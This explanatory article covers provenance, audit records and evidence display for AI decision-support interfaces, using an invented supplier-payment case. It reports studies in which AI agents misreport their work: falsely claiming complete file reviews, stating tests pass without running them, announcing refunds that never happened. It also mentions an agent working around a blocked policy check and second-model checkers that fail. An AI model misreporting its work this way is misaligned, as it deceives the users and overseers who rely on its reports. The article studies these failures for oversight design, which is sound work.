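# Showing provenance and evidence in AI decision-support interfaces

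## The audit record and the screen a decision-maker sees

An AI decision-support interface is the screen on which a person, the decision-maker, approves or rejects an AI system's proposal, such as a payment, a hire or a change to a patient's notes. There is often a stored record of the work that led to the proposal, covering the documents the system opened, the searches it ran and the permissions people gave. The record can hold hundreds of entries, but the screen has room for only a few and the decision-maker has limited time. Designers therefore need to make a short display, and the difficulty is building it from the evidence itself rather than from the AI system's description of the evidence.

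Provenance is information about where a piece of data or text came from and what people or programs did to it. In AI research, the word can also mean the origins of a model's training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) uses it mainly in that sense. Someone approving a payment needs the provenance of one piece of work, which is much easier to record than the origins of training data.

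### Agents, tool calls and event recorders

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, whose output determines the program's next step. The model only produces text, so to use a tool, such as a search, a database query or a payment form, it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a final message. Each request, together with its arguments and result, is a tool call.

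Every tool call passes through ordinary software, which can store a copy. An event recorder sits outside the model and stores each event as it happens, so the model does not write the record. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder built for scientific work. A programmer adds one line above a tool's code, and the recorder then captures the inputs and outputs of every run. A wrapper around the language model captures the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how varied the output is.

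The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where a language model chooses the control settings for each layer from the scores of a physics simulation. Each choice feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread upwards through the part, and the engineers want to trace a bad layer back to the prompt behind it. The evaluation is preliminary, and the live link between sensors and simulation was still unfinished. It shows that automatic capture is practical but does not test whether anyone makes better decisions with the resulting record.

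### An invented payment with 214 events

The following case is invented, and later examples return to it. A procurement officer must release or hold a payment to a supplier. An AI agent has prepared the payment, and an event recorder has stored 214 events, numbered E1 to E214. Six of them matter:

| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| E12 | The agent read an invoice for 42,000 euros |
| E31 | The agent read the contract |
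| E88 | The department head approved 42,000 euros to the account ending 204 |
| E140 | The agent read a revised invoice for 48,200 euros, account ending 771 |
| E197 | A search for written consent to the increase returned nothing |
| E214 | The agent proposed a payment of 48,200 euros |

The agent's summary reads, "Approved by the department head; the increase is in line with the contract." An officer who reads only this summary has no reason to hold the payment, even though the audit record behind the screen contains 214 events. If the screen also shows E88 next to E140 from the same record, the officer notices that the approval was for 6,200 euros less and that the revised invoice names a different bank account.

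### What an audit record has to contain

The audit record is the complete stored sequence of events in a piece of AI-assisted work, with times, inputs and results. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant events as the actions that some policy might govern: tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals, and task handovers between agents. The list does not include the model's internal states.

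Action coverage and record fidelity are easy to confuse. Action coverage is the share of an agent's actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that someone can recover for each recorded action. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer, it scores well on coverage but is nearly useless.

Fidelity also limits what can be checked from the record. Suppose E88 held only the words "approval granted". The rule "never pay more than the approved sum" could not be checked, because the log would not contain that sum. The verdict on the payment would be "undecidable", a third value alongside "comply" and "violate". Nian and colleagues prove that this holds for any rule with a required field that no relevant step recorded, however many other events are logged. They concede that the result is not deep, but it means that whoever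 chose the fields of E88, possibly years ago and for some other purpose, determined what the officer can check today.

An audit log can also omit context. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log records both actions but omits that a policy check blocked a first email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a run with no problems from one in which the agent worked around a rule. When a log contains no approval, the auditor also cannot tell whether nobody gave one or the recorder missed it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but leave the problem open.

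Then there is the question of whether anyone changed the record afterwards. Nian and colleagues grade protection on four levels:

- no protection at all;
- append-only storage, where nobody can delete or reorder entries;
- a hash chain, where each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint linking it to the one before;
- digital signatures, which an outsider can check without trusting the system that made the record.

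With a hash chain, an employee who changed 42,000 to 48,200 in E88 would break every link after it. Delay seems a weak reason to omit the chain, since checking actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests. None of this protects against an entry that was wrong when the recorder stored it.

Approvals need special care because organisations tend to scatter them over email threads, configuration files and tracking tools, as Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. The paper recommends recording approvals, waivers and sign-offs as separate events, with their reasons and scope, beside the technical events. Most of it concerns the life of a model, such as who approved its training data and which version was running on a given day, but the same principle applies directly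 to decision support. E88 is useful to the officer only because it is in the same record as E214.

### The PROV vocabulary

A list of events in order of time does not show how they connect. The standard vocabulary for the connections comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many of the web's technical standards. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types:

- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page or one version of a contract.
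- An **activity** takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

In PROV, an agent can be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term is broader than in "AI agent". The department head is also a PROV agent.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) works through the case of a newspaper chart on crime. A blogger suspects an error in the chart and traces its provenance. Derek, acting for a firm called Chart Generators Inc., was responsible for combining a government dataset with a list of regions to produce figures grouped by region, and for drawing the chart from those figures. The blogger now knows where the error could have entered and whom to ask.

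Here is part of the payment in the same vocabulary. By convention the arrows point from later things to earlier ones.

```
payment proposal, E214 (entity)
    --wasGeneratedBy-->     drafting the payment (activity)
drafting the payment (activity)
    --used-->               revised invoice, E140 (entity)
    --wasAssociatedWith-->  AI agent (agent)
AI agent (agent)
    --actedOnBehalfOf-->    the company (agent)
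revised invoice, E140 (entity)
    --wasDerivedFrom-->     first invoice, E12 (entity)
approval of 42,000 euros, E88 (entity)
    --wasAttributedTo-->    department head (agent)
```

No arrow connects the approval at the bottom to the payment proposal. Anyone who claims that the department head approved this payment has to add an arrow that no event in the record supplies.

In PROV, the fact that an activity used one thing and produced another does not mean that the second came from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. Similarly, the agent read the contract at E31, but the contract may have had no effect on the sum in E214.

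The 2013 PROV standard predates language-model agents, so Souza and colleagues extended it. They treat an AI agent as a subtype of PROV agent, each tool run and language-model call as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. A user can then trace a decision back through the response, the prompt and the data in the prompt. A plain PROV record of files and programs would not have contained this chain.

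### Influence and support

The missing arrow in the payment diagram is a kind of link that PROV does not have. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording agents' behaviour and sorts the links between items into nine types. Seven are PROV relations or narrower versions of them, such as a step using a file, an output coming from a step, or one item replacing another. The other two, "support" and "contradict", have no counterpart in PROV. They compare the content of two items, whereas PROV describes how things came about.

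Wang and colleagues distinguish a run's execution provenance from its evidence tracing. Execution provenance is the whole graph of what the agent read and did, with every type of link. Evidence tracing is a view of that graph limited to the links that bear on a claim: support, contradiction, invalidation by newer information, and derivation of one piece of content from another. The two can differ because a tool's output can change a decision without justifying it, and two quite different runs can rest on the same evidence.

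They also label each link by its origin, which affects how far a reader can rely on it. An *instrumented* link comes from the software that ran the agent, and anyone can check it against the log. An *inferred* link is a judgement that a person or a model made afterwards. A *declared* link, the weakest of the three, is the agent's own assertion, such as a citation it wrote. An instrumented link can show that drafting the payment used the revised invoice, but not that the contract supports the increase, because support is not an event that software can observe.

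For an auditable agent with tools and memory, Wang and colleagues advise against logging in finer detail than individual steps. Step-by-step logging already captures what the agent used and produced, and more detail, even down to single words, would not provide evidence of support. To make the record more trustworthy, they would instead spend the money on replaying runs with an item removed, to see whether the outcome changes, and on having people judge support under fixed rules.

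The survey's 71 works were found by starting from 15 chosen works and following citations outwards. Seventeen of the 71 are preprints without peer review, and no second person independently checked the coding. The gaps it reports may therefore not extend beyond this collection, but they are large. None of the 25 benchmark entries it catalogues tests the whole chain from evidence to action, and the published descriptions of the recording systems it covers do not mention protection against tampering.

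### Recorded, copied and generated text

On a screen, all of this arrives as words and numbers in more or less the same typeface. They have different makers, though.

Some of the text is recorded. The event recorder wrote the time of E197, the name of the search tool and the count of zero results. Other text is copied. Software took "48,200 euros" character for character from the revised invoice, so it is a verbatim quotation. PROV has a relation for quotation, which it treats as a form of derivation where someone repeats all or part of an entity. The quotation shows that the invoice contains those words, but the supplier may have written the wrong amount. The language model generated the rest. "The increase is in line with the contract" is generated text and also an inference, a conclusion that no source or event states.

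The event recorder also stores text that the model generated. The agent's summary sits in the audit record with a timestamp and perhaps a digital signature, but these prove only that the model produced that sentence at that time. Wang and colleagues likewise treat an agent's written reasoning as model output, not as an observation of how it reached its answer. "It's in the log" is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds, because the reader also needs to know who or what wrote the logged text.

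The word "trace" tends to obscure the difference between the audit record and what the screen shows. Wang and colleagues use it for all the recorded material of a run. Here it means the part of the record that an interface shows to a person, which often mixes tool calls with text that the model wrote about its steps.

### Why a complete record can still be unreadable

Even if the company's audit record contains all 214 events, with every field, linked in a hash chain, the officer can open it and still be unable to decide.

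One problem is that the record is sorted by time, which doesn't suit the officer's question. To check the approval against the payment, the officer has to compare E88 with E214, which have 125 other entries between them, and has to know in advance that these are the two to compare. Nothing in a list sorted by time marks an entry as important, and Wang and colleagues deliberately don't treat "came after" as a link of any kind.

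Important entries can also look routine. E197 is probably the most useful event in the record for anyone inclined to hold the payment, but it appears in the log as a search that ran without error and returned an empty list. A check for duplicate invoices would look the same. An evidence gap, meaning something the decision depends on that the record lacks or that a search failed to find, has no distinctive appearance in the log.

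Much of the stored material is for machines. Identifiers, settings, processor loads and entire prompts help an engineer reproduce a fault. Souza and colleagues' diagram of the printing job shows only two layers, though such a job can have thousands, and it omits several classes of data that their database holds. If the people who designed the record have to cut this much to explain it to other researchers, a procurement officer is unlikely to understand the raw version.

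So every usable display shows a selection from the record, whether a fixed rule, a designer or a model makes that selection. The agent's very short summary of the payment is also a selection: it includes the approval and the contract but omits the two sums, the change of account and the empty search.

### Audit trail and decision trail

Once a display selects what to show, the audit record no longer describes the information the decision-maker had. TechTarget, a trade publication on business technology, distinguishes an audit trail from a decision trail. An audit trail shows what happened, when, which user or system did it, and whether someone approved it. A decision trail also shows what evidence was available, what the AI system summarised, ranked or recommended, and what the reviewer saw. It then shows what the reviewer accepted, rejected, edited or escalated, which rule applied, and who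 owned the final decision.

The article argues from examples such as hiring and offers no data, but the payment example shows why the distinction is needed. If the officer released the 48,200 euros and the supplier's real account turned out to be the one ending 204, the audit trail would hold the 214 events and the release. An investigator could conclude that the officer had the revised account number and ignored it. That conclusion would be unfair if the screen showed only the agent's two-part sentence. Nothing in the audit trail would reveal this, but the decision trail would, because it includes the screen itself.

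Ojewale and colleagues use the term "audit trail" more broadly, for their whole proposal, which includes approvals and the reasons for them. One of their scenarios requires some of the information that TechTarget puts in the decision trail. A health system uses an AI tool to draft visit notes, follow-up on abnormal test results starts to get worse, and the safety team wants to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. The team needs to see each draft next to the version the clinician signed, because a log of drafts and signatures would not show how much was edited.

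A decision trail for the payment would store the exact wording of the summary, the list of events the interface displayed, which of them the officer opened, and the choice the officer made. Software can record all of that, but it can't record what the officer took in. Establishing what the officer "relied on" is harder still, because it is a claim about what the officer would have done without the item. Wang and colleagues treat such claims about an AI agent as inferences, to be tested by replaying the run with the item removed, but an officer's decision can't be replayed that way.

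## Why an agent's own report cannot stand in for the record

If the officer in the payment case sees only the agent's summary, the decision depends on how well that summary matches the 214 events behind it. Most measurements of this match come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands in software projects, because developers have made thousands of those agents' logs public.

### Plan, log and self-report

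An agent leaves three records of its work. The stated plan is its description of what it will do. The executed log is the sequence of tool calls it made. The self-report is its account of what it did, usually its final message. The model writes both the plan and the self-report, so only the log can be used to check them.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the three records in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions recorded with the developers' consent. To make prose comparable with tool calls, the researchers sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types: read, write, execute (running a command or a test), network, orchestrate (managing task lists and helper agents) and other. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the steps and claims from the agents' prose.

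For a plan P, a log L and a self-report R, they define divergence, omission and repair:

$$\mathrm{Div}(P,L) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(P,L)}{|P|}$$

$$\mathrm{Om}(L,R) = 1 - \frac{|\{a \in L : \exists c \in R,\ \mathrm{match}(c) = a\}|}{|L|}$$

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}$$

Vertical bars denote the number of items. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Divergence is the share of planned steps that did not happen in the planned order. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Repair is positive when the steps in the report match the plan more closely than they match the log.

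Take a smaller invented payment. The agent planned to read the contract, look up the supplier's bank details on its website and draft the payment. Afterwards it reported, "I read the contract, confirmed the bank details on the supplier's website and drafted the payment." The log contains ten actions:

| No. | Logged action | Type | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the first invoice | read | no |
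| 2 | Read the contract | read | yes |
| 3 | Read the approval | read | no |
| 4 | Read the revised invoice | read | no |
| 5 | Searched for duplicate invoices, found none | read | no |
| 6 | Searched the mailbox for consent to the increase, found nothing | read | no |
| 7 | Searched the contract folder for consent, found nothing | read | no |
| 8 | Ran a tax calculation | execute | no |
| 9 | Wrote the payment draft | write | yes |
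| 10 | Ran the form's validity check | execute | no |

The report refers to two of the ten actions, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The claim about the website matches no action, because the agent never visited it, but false claims do not affect omission. The formula also does not distinguish between leaving out a tax calculation and leaving out two failed searches for the supplier's consent. Divergence is 1 − 2/3, about 0.33. Repair is 3/3 − 2/3, also about 0.33, because all three reported steps are in the plan and only two are in the log.

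### What 5,851 coding sessions show

Omission can be measured only in sessions with both a report and a log, and 5,115 sessions had both. The mean omission rate was 0.906, so the average report mentioned about one action in eleven.

The omission rate is high partly because of how it is calculated. Each claim can match at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" counts as reporting one edit and omitting eleven. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. At those numbers, the omission rate is at least 0.93 however accurate the report is. The rate therefore mostly measures how short the reports are, and it would be wrong to read it as a rate of concealment.

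Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of a log someone could rebuild from the report. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the report and asked it to list the types of action behind it. Over 5,289 sessions, the lists scored a mean F1 of 0.202 against the real logs. F1 combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of real items that were listed, and a perfect list scores 1. The statement that a reader recovers about a fifth of the log is based on this score. Even that fifth lacks detail, because the model only had to get the number of reads, writes and so on right and didn't have to name any files. The study had no human readers, and a developer who knows the project might do better.

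A thin report gave little warning of problems with the agent's work. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. Recoverability was the same whether or not the agent had kept to its plan.

Agents dropped an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The median repair score was zero across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. They leaned towards it more as agents departed further from it, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of that correlation is built in, because when divergence is zero the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report can't fit the plan better than the log and repair can't be positive. But the formula doesn't force repair above zero when divergence is high, and in those sessions the reports did resemble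 the abandoned plan more than the work. The invented report above has this fault because it includes a planned website visit that the agent never made.

Some of the hand-checked claims were plainly false. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. Another reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code, when its log contained eleven calls that only inspected earlier work. The study gives no reliable overall rate for such claims because the model meant to judge them failed validation.

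### File reviews with unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, concentrated on a claim that a log can settle, namely whether the agent read what it said it had read. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files);
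- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files);
- a check of 240 mathematical proofs;
- a planning brief based on 519 documents from a software team.

One study ran twelve models 20 times on each task. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even under this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

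Of those 774 incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not disclose the gap, although the prompt had asked it to describe the scope of its review. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full.

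Some misleading reports contained no false statements. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, and checking it against the log would reveal no error. But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and this one had not read 85 of the files.

Each task also contained between one and four planted defects, such as full payment-card numbers that the billing service stored and returned. Smyth and colleagues counted how many of them each report missed:

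| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, gap not disclosed | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, complete review claimed | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 76.8% |

Runs in which the agent falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Unread files explain much of the difference, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim did not cause the misses, but it removes the user's reason to look again. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, though their users knew that the review was partial. Many of their runs were also proof reviews, where the defects were harder to find.

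In a separate experiment, six models were either required to hand parts of the review to helper agents or forbidden to, with 600 runs per condition. Required delegation cut incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of these with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Delegation therefore reduced the number of misleading reports from about 276 to 183, but any gap that remained in a review was less likely to appear in the report.

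These percentages do not describe file reviews in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. Software measured which files each agent touched, but Claude Opus 4.8 decided whether the report was misleading. It gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the incomplete runs, which is evidence that its verdicts were consistent but not that they were accurate.

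### Unfaithful claims in ordinary work

Planted defects and fixed tasks do not closely match daily use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 real reports from SWE-chat and compared each report's claims with the record that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. "Unfaithful" covers both claims that the record contradicts and claims that go further than the record supports, so the share of reports containing a known falsehood may be lower. Claims that the annotators could not resolve did not count as unfaithful.

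To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues used a different set, 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories, and a few claims belong to more than one:

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had sent the code to a different place from the one the user needed |
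| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had added four |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as live and healthy, but the health check belonged to the previous version |

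These shares describe mistakes that a user noticed and an agent conceded, and the mix among unnoticed mistakes may be quite different. The health-check example is the closest to the payment case. The check had succeeded, and the department head had approved a payment at E88, but in each case the evidence concerned an earlier version. A reader who checks only whether there was an approval will correctly find one and still make the mistake.

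The disputed claims came from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Across 20,574 sessions, it identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. The count excludes mistakes that no developer objected to. More than a quarter of the sessions come from SWE-chat, so the three studies that use it do not independently confirm each other.

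Users also describe this problem unprompted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) found 6,623 accounts of failed delegation in Reddit posts, mostly from communities with a strong interest in coding. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misrepresented what it did. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated such misrepresentation among the failures that were severe and hard to notice. The Reddit share does not show how often this happens, because the ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with how often survey participants had encountered them.

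There is less evidence from outside coding. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined simulated customer service, which is closer to a payment desk. In a little under half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed success at the end, for example by announcing a refund that the database did not contain. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state of the system, the figure was 3%. Independent checking may explain the difference, but one such domain is not enough to establish that.

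Agents' admissions of failure may deserve more trust than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine of the final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small enough that the result is only a hint, but it suggests that an interface should use its limited space to check claims of completion.

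### Asking a second model to check the report

Few people will check a report against hundreds of events, so another model could do it instead. Published results for this approach range from nearly useless to very good.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules could not classify. They then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The human coder found 63 of these claims unsupported, but the model had judged 37 of those 63 to be supported. The model agreed with the coder so little (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the level expected by chance) that the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were true.

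Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector with GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model. It scored 93.06% macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful ones. They also gave the same model the same material with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The counts from the failed check allow the same measures, so all three can go in one table:

| | Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's checker | GPT-6 Astra, one-line request | FaithDetector |
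|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the test | 99 | 2,356 | 2,356 |
| Unsupported claims caught | 41% | 60% | 87% |
| Alarms that were correct | 79% | 79% | 91% |
| Macro-F1 | 56% | 80% | 93% |

The columns cannot be compared fairly. The 99 claims were those left after the rules had dealt with claims that named a file or a command. Many had no clear yes-or-no answer. When the coder could also choose "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial", but the final test allowed only yes or no. Yang and colleagues excluded claims whose truth they could not determine, which made their test easier.

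The two checkers also worked differently. The weaker one received a claim and a list of candidate actions, and returned a verdict. FaithDetector received the whole report and the record that preceded it, and its instructions drew on the four categories of mistake. The gap between 60% and 87% shows that the procedure mattered even with the same model, but the comparison does not show which part helped.

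FaithDetector's published rates imply that roughly 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful, and that it missed about 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms. One false alarm concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The annotators accepted that the command had created it, while FaithDetector required separate confirmation. The annotations may also share errors with the detector, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Because FaithDetector examines the claims in a report, it is not designed to find what the report leaves out, such as the 85 unread files that a true sentence about compilation did not mention.

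Advani is more pessimistic about model judges. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were tested under several prompts on telling false claims of success from real successes in customer service, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete. Newer models may do better.

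The same paper also reports an AUROC of 0.54 on app-based tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Every run in that test had failed, and the test compared agents that claimed success with agents that admitted failure. A perfect judge of completion would therefore answer "not completed" every time and score no better than chance.

A checker also needs access to the steps the agent took. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a model that saw only a customer-support agent's goal and final answer raised false alarms on 33% of correct runs, even though it had been instructed not to treat being unable to verify something as evidence of a fault.

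For the payment screen, this makes a second model more useful for raising doubts than for giving an all-clear. Its verdict is an inference, like the agent's summary, so the officer needs to see the log entry behind any alarm, exactly as software recorded it. Some checks need no model. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's rules decided 45.2% of claim verdicts, for example by searching the log for a named file. A match shows that the agent did something with the file, but not that the report described the result correctly.

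### Displayed reasoning

Many products also display the reasoning text that a model generates before its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls this text faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and argues that it does not always represent the computation behind the answer. Users may also see a rewritten version of the text. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), Anthropic's user interface showed a summary of the reasoning in March 2026, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) treats the reasoning and its displayed form as separate, and does not assume that either is a faithful record. If the payment agent's reasoning included the words "the contract allows this increase", the officer would still need to see the clause in the contract.

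## Quoting sources exactly and opening the originals

The payment of 48,200 euros depends on one sentence in the contract that the agent read at E31: "Price increases above 5% require the buyer's prior written consent." The rise from 42,000 to 48,200 euros is 14.8%, so the supplier needed written consent, and the search at E197 found none. If the screen instead showed the paraphrase "The contract allows moderate price increases without consent," a lawyer could just about defend it, since the clause does not restrict increases of up to 5%. But the officer could not compare 14.8% with "moderate" and would have no reason to suspect that the contract contains a number.

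Showing the clause itself avoids this, as long as the text on the screen matches the contract exactly. It may not match if a language model reproduces the clause, because the model generates the words again and may change them.

### Selecting a passage by identifier

In the safest design, the model never supplies the wording of the quotation. For the contract, it works like this:

1. When the agent opens the contract, software stores a copy and divides the text into short passages.
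2. Software gives each passage an identifier, such as "supply contract, version 3, clause 7.2", and sends the model the passages with their identifiers.
3. The model writes its comment and, where it wants a quotation, the identifier of a passage.
4. Software looks up the identifier in the stored copy. If no passage has that identifier, software rejects the quotation.
5. Software copies the passage into a box that looks different from the model's comment, and adds a link to its place in the contract.

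The model chose clause 7.2, but software supplied every word in the box. If the model had chosen clause 7.1, the officer would see the exact wording of the wrong clause.

*Deterministic Quoting* (Yeung, 2024) describes a system of this kind from Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. The model writes out the whole passage with its reference string, but software discards the model's version and uses the reference string to fetch the original, which appears in a blue box. Preparing the documents takes much of the effort, because a full page is too much to read in a box and a passage that breaks off mid-section confuses people. Reference strings also cause problems when two documents share a title or the collection holds several revisions of the same document.

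In a test with 60 cases, the blue boxes contained no altered text, as the design guarantees. False statements outside the boxes fell from 12% to 2%, and the share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of about one case. The data are private and Yeung calls the results preliminary, so the results mainly suggest that the method doesn't make the rest of the answer worse.

Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, ran a larger comparison on clinical guidelines. In one version, the model returned only line numbers and software rebuilt the text from them. In another, the model had to copy the relevant sentences itself, word for word. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B on 96 questions about short guidelines from a London hospital:

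| | Model returns line numbers | Model copies sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference answer's words that appeared | 94% | 83% |
| Share of displayed words that were in the reference answer | 54% | 79% |
| Average length | 109 words | 45 words |

Ive and colleagues prefer line numbers to copying because missing guidance can harm a patient. Someone who considered missing text and irrelevant text equally bad would choose copying, which had the higher F1 score (77% against 63%). Longer answers also tend to include more of the reference text simply because they are longer. On national guidelines averaging over 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini selected lines totaling 441 words per question, and only 15% of those words were in the reference answer. A procurement officer who asked one question about a long contract might get a full page of clauses back.

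Asking the model for less text can lead to omissions. In a third version, the model had to copy the smallest safe set of sentences. Three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the study, rated its answers and the line-number answers to the same 96 questions. They found major omissions in 16.7% of the minimal answers and in none of the line-number answers. One minimal answer about inflammation around the heart gave the core treatment but omitted the cardiology follow-up and the drug that protects the stomach. Yet the clinicians rated 85.4% of the minimal answers "very relevant", compared with 69.8% of the line-number answers. A short quotation can thus look better while omitting something the reader needs. For the payment screen, this favours displaying whole clauses over asking the model for the shortest sufficient extract.

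### Checking a quotation that the model wrote

Other systems let the model write the quotation, then search the source for exactly the same sequence of characters, a check called string matching. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. Three models had to decide whether each trial accepted patients with localised cancer, patients whose cancer had spread, or both, and support the decision with a quotation. The check ignored only differences in spacing. A judge model then saw only the decision and the quotation, and had to assess whether the quotation supported the decision.

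| Model | Returned quotations that matched exactly | Decisions that judges found supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.8% | 73.8–78.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 48.0–59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.5% | 67.2–73.5% |

The first column is calculated from the published shares of runs with a quotation and runs with a matching quotation. The second column gives ranges because each of the three models also served as a judge. The judges may have been too strict or too lenient, but the gap between the columns is wide enough that exact wording is clearly weak evidence of support. Requiring quotations also reduced Claude Opus 4.5's decision accuracy from 78.5% to 72.5%, while the other two models showed no significant change.

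Another weakness of string matching is that the model can begin and end the quotation anywhere. The words "require the buyer's prior written consent" occur in clause 7.2, so they would pass the check even if the quotation omitted the threshold. An officer reviewing a 3% increase would then hold a payment that needed no consent. Having the model select passages by identifier prevents this if the stored passages are whole clauses.

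The check can also reject an accurate quotation because of a curly apostrophe in "buyer's" or a word split across two lines in the contract. Software can tolerate such differences, but it should then display the matching text from the contract instead of the model's output.

### A link after a paraphrase

Chat systems mostly offer less than this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) examined nine of them in July 2025. All nine placed references inside the answer and eight displayed web links, but only three let users highlight text to cite or quote it. Some references pointed to missing pages or nonexistent sources. In a small user study, few participants clicked on any references.

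A link after "The contract allows moderate price increases without consent" would open a contract of perhaps thirty pages. The officer would have to find clause 7.2, read it and notice that the paraphrase left out a number, which is work the display should have saved.

### From GopherCite to character positions

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters that answered questions from web pages or a supplied document. It wrote an answer, then the title of a document, then a quotation. A method called constrained sampling kept the quotation exact by blocking any continuation that did not occur in the document. Without this constraint, an early version of the model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time. Human raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set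 of factual questions to be both plausible and supported by the quotation, and 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation.

Two years later, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tried to make models quote with no document in front of them. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has a model write several answers to each question and trains it to prefer those that repeat more text from a trusted collection, in this case Wikipedia. They measured repetition with the QUIP score of a text *x* against a collection *C*:

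$$\mathrm{QUIP}_C(x) = \frac{\text{25-character strings in } x \text{ that occur in } C}{\text{all 25-character strings in } x}$$

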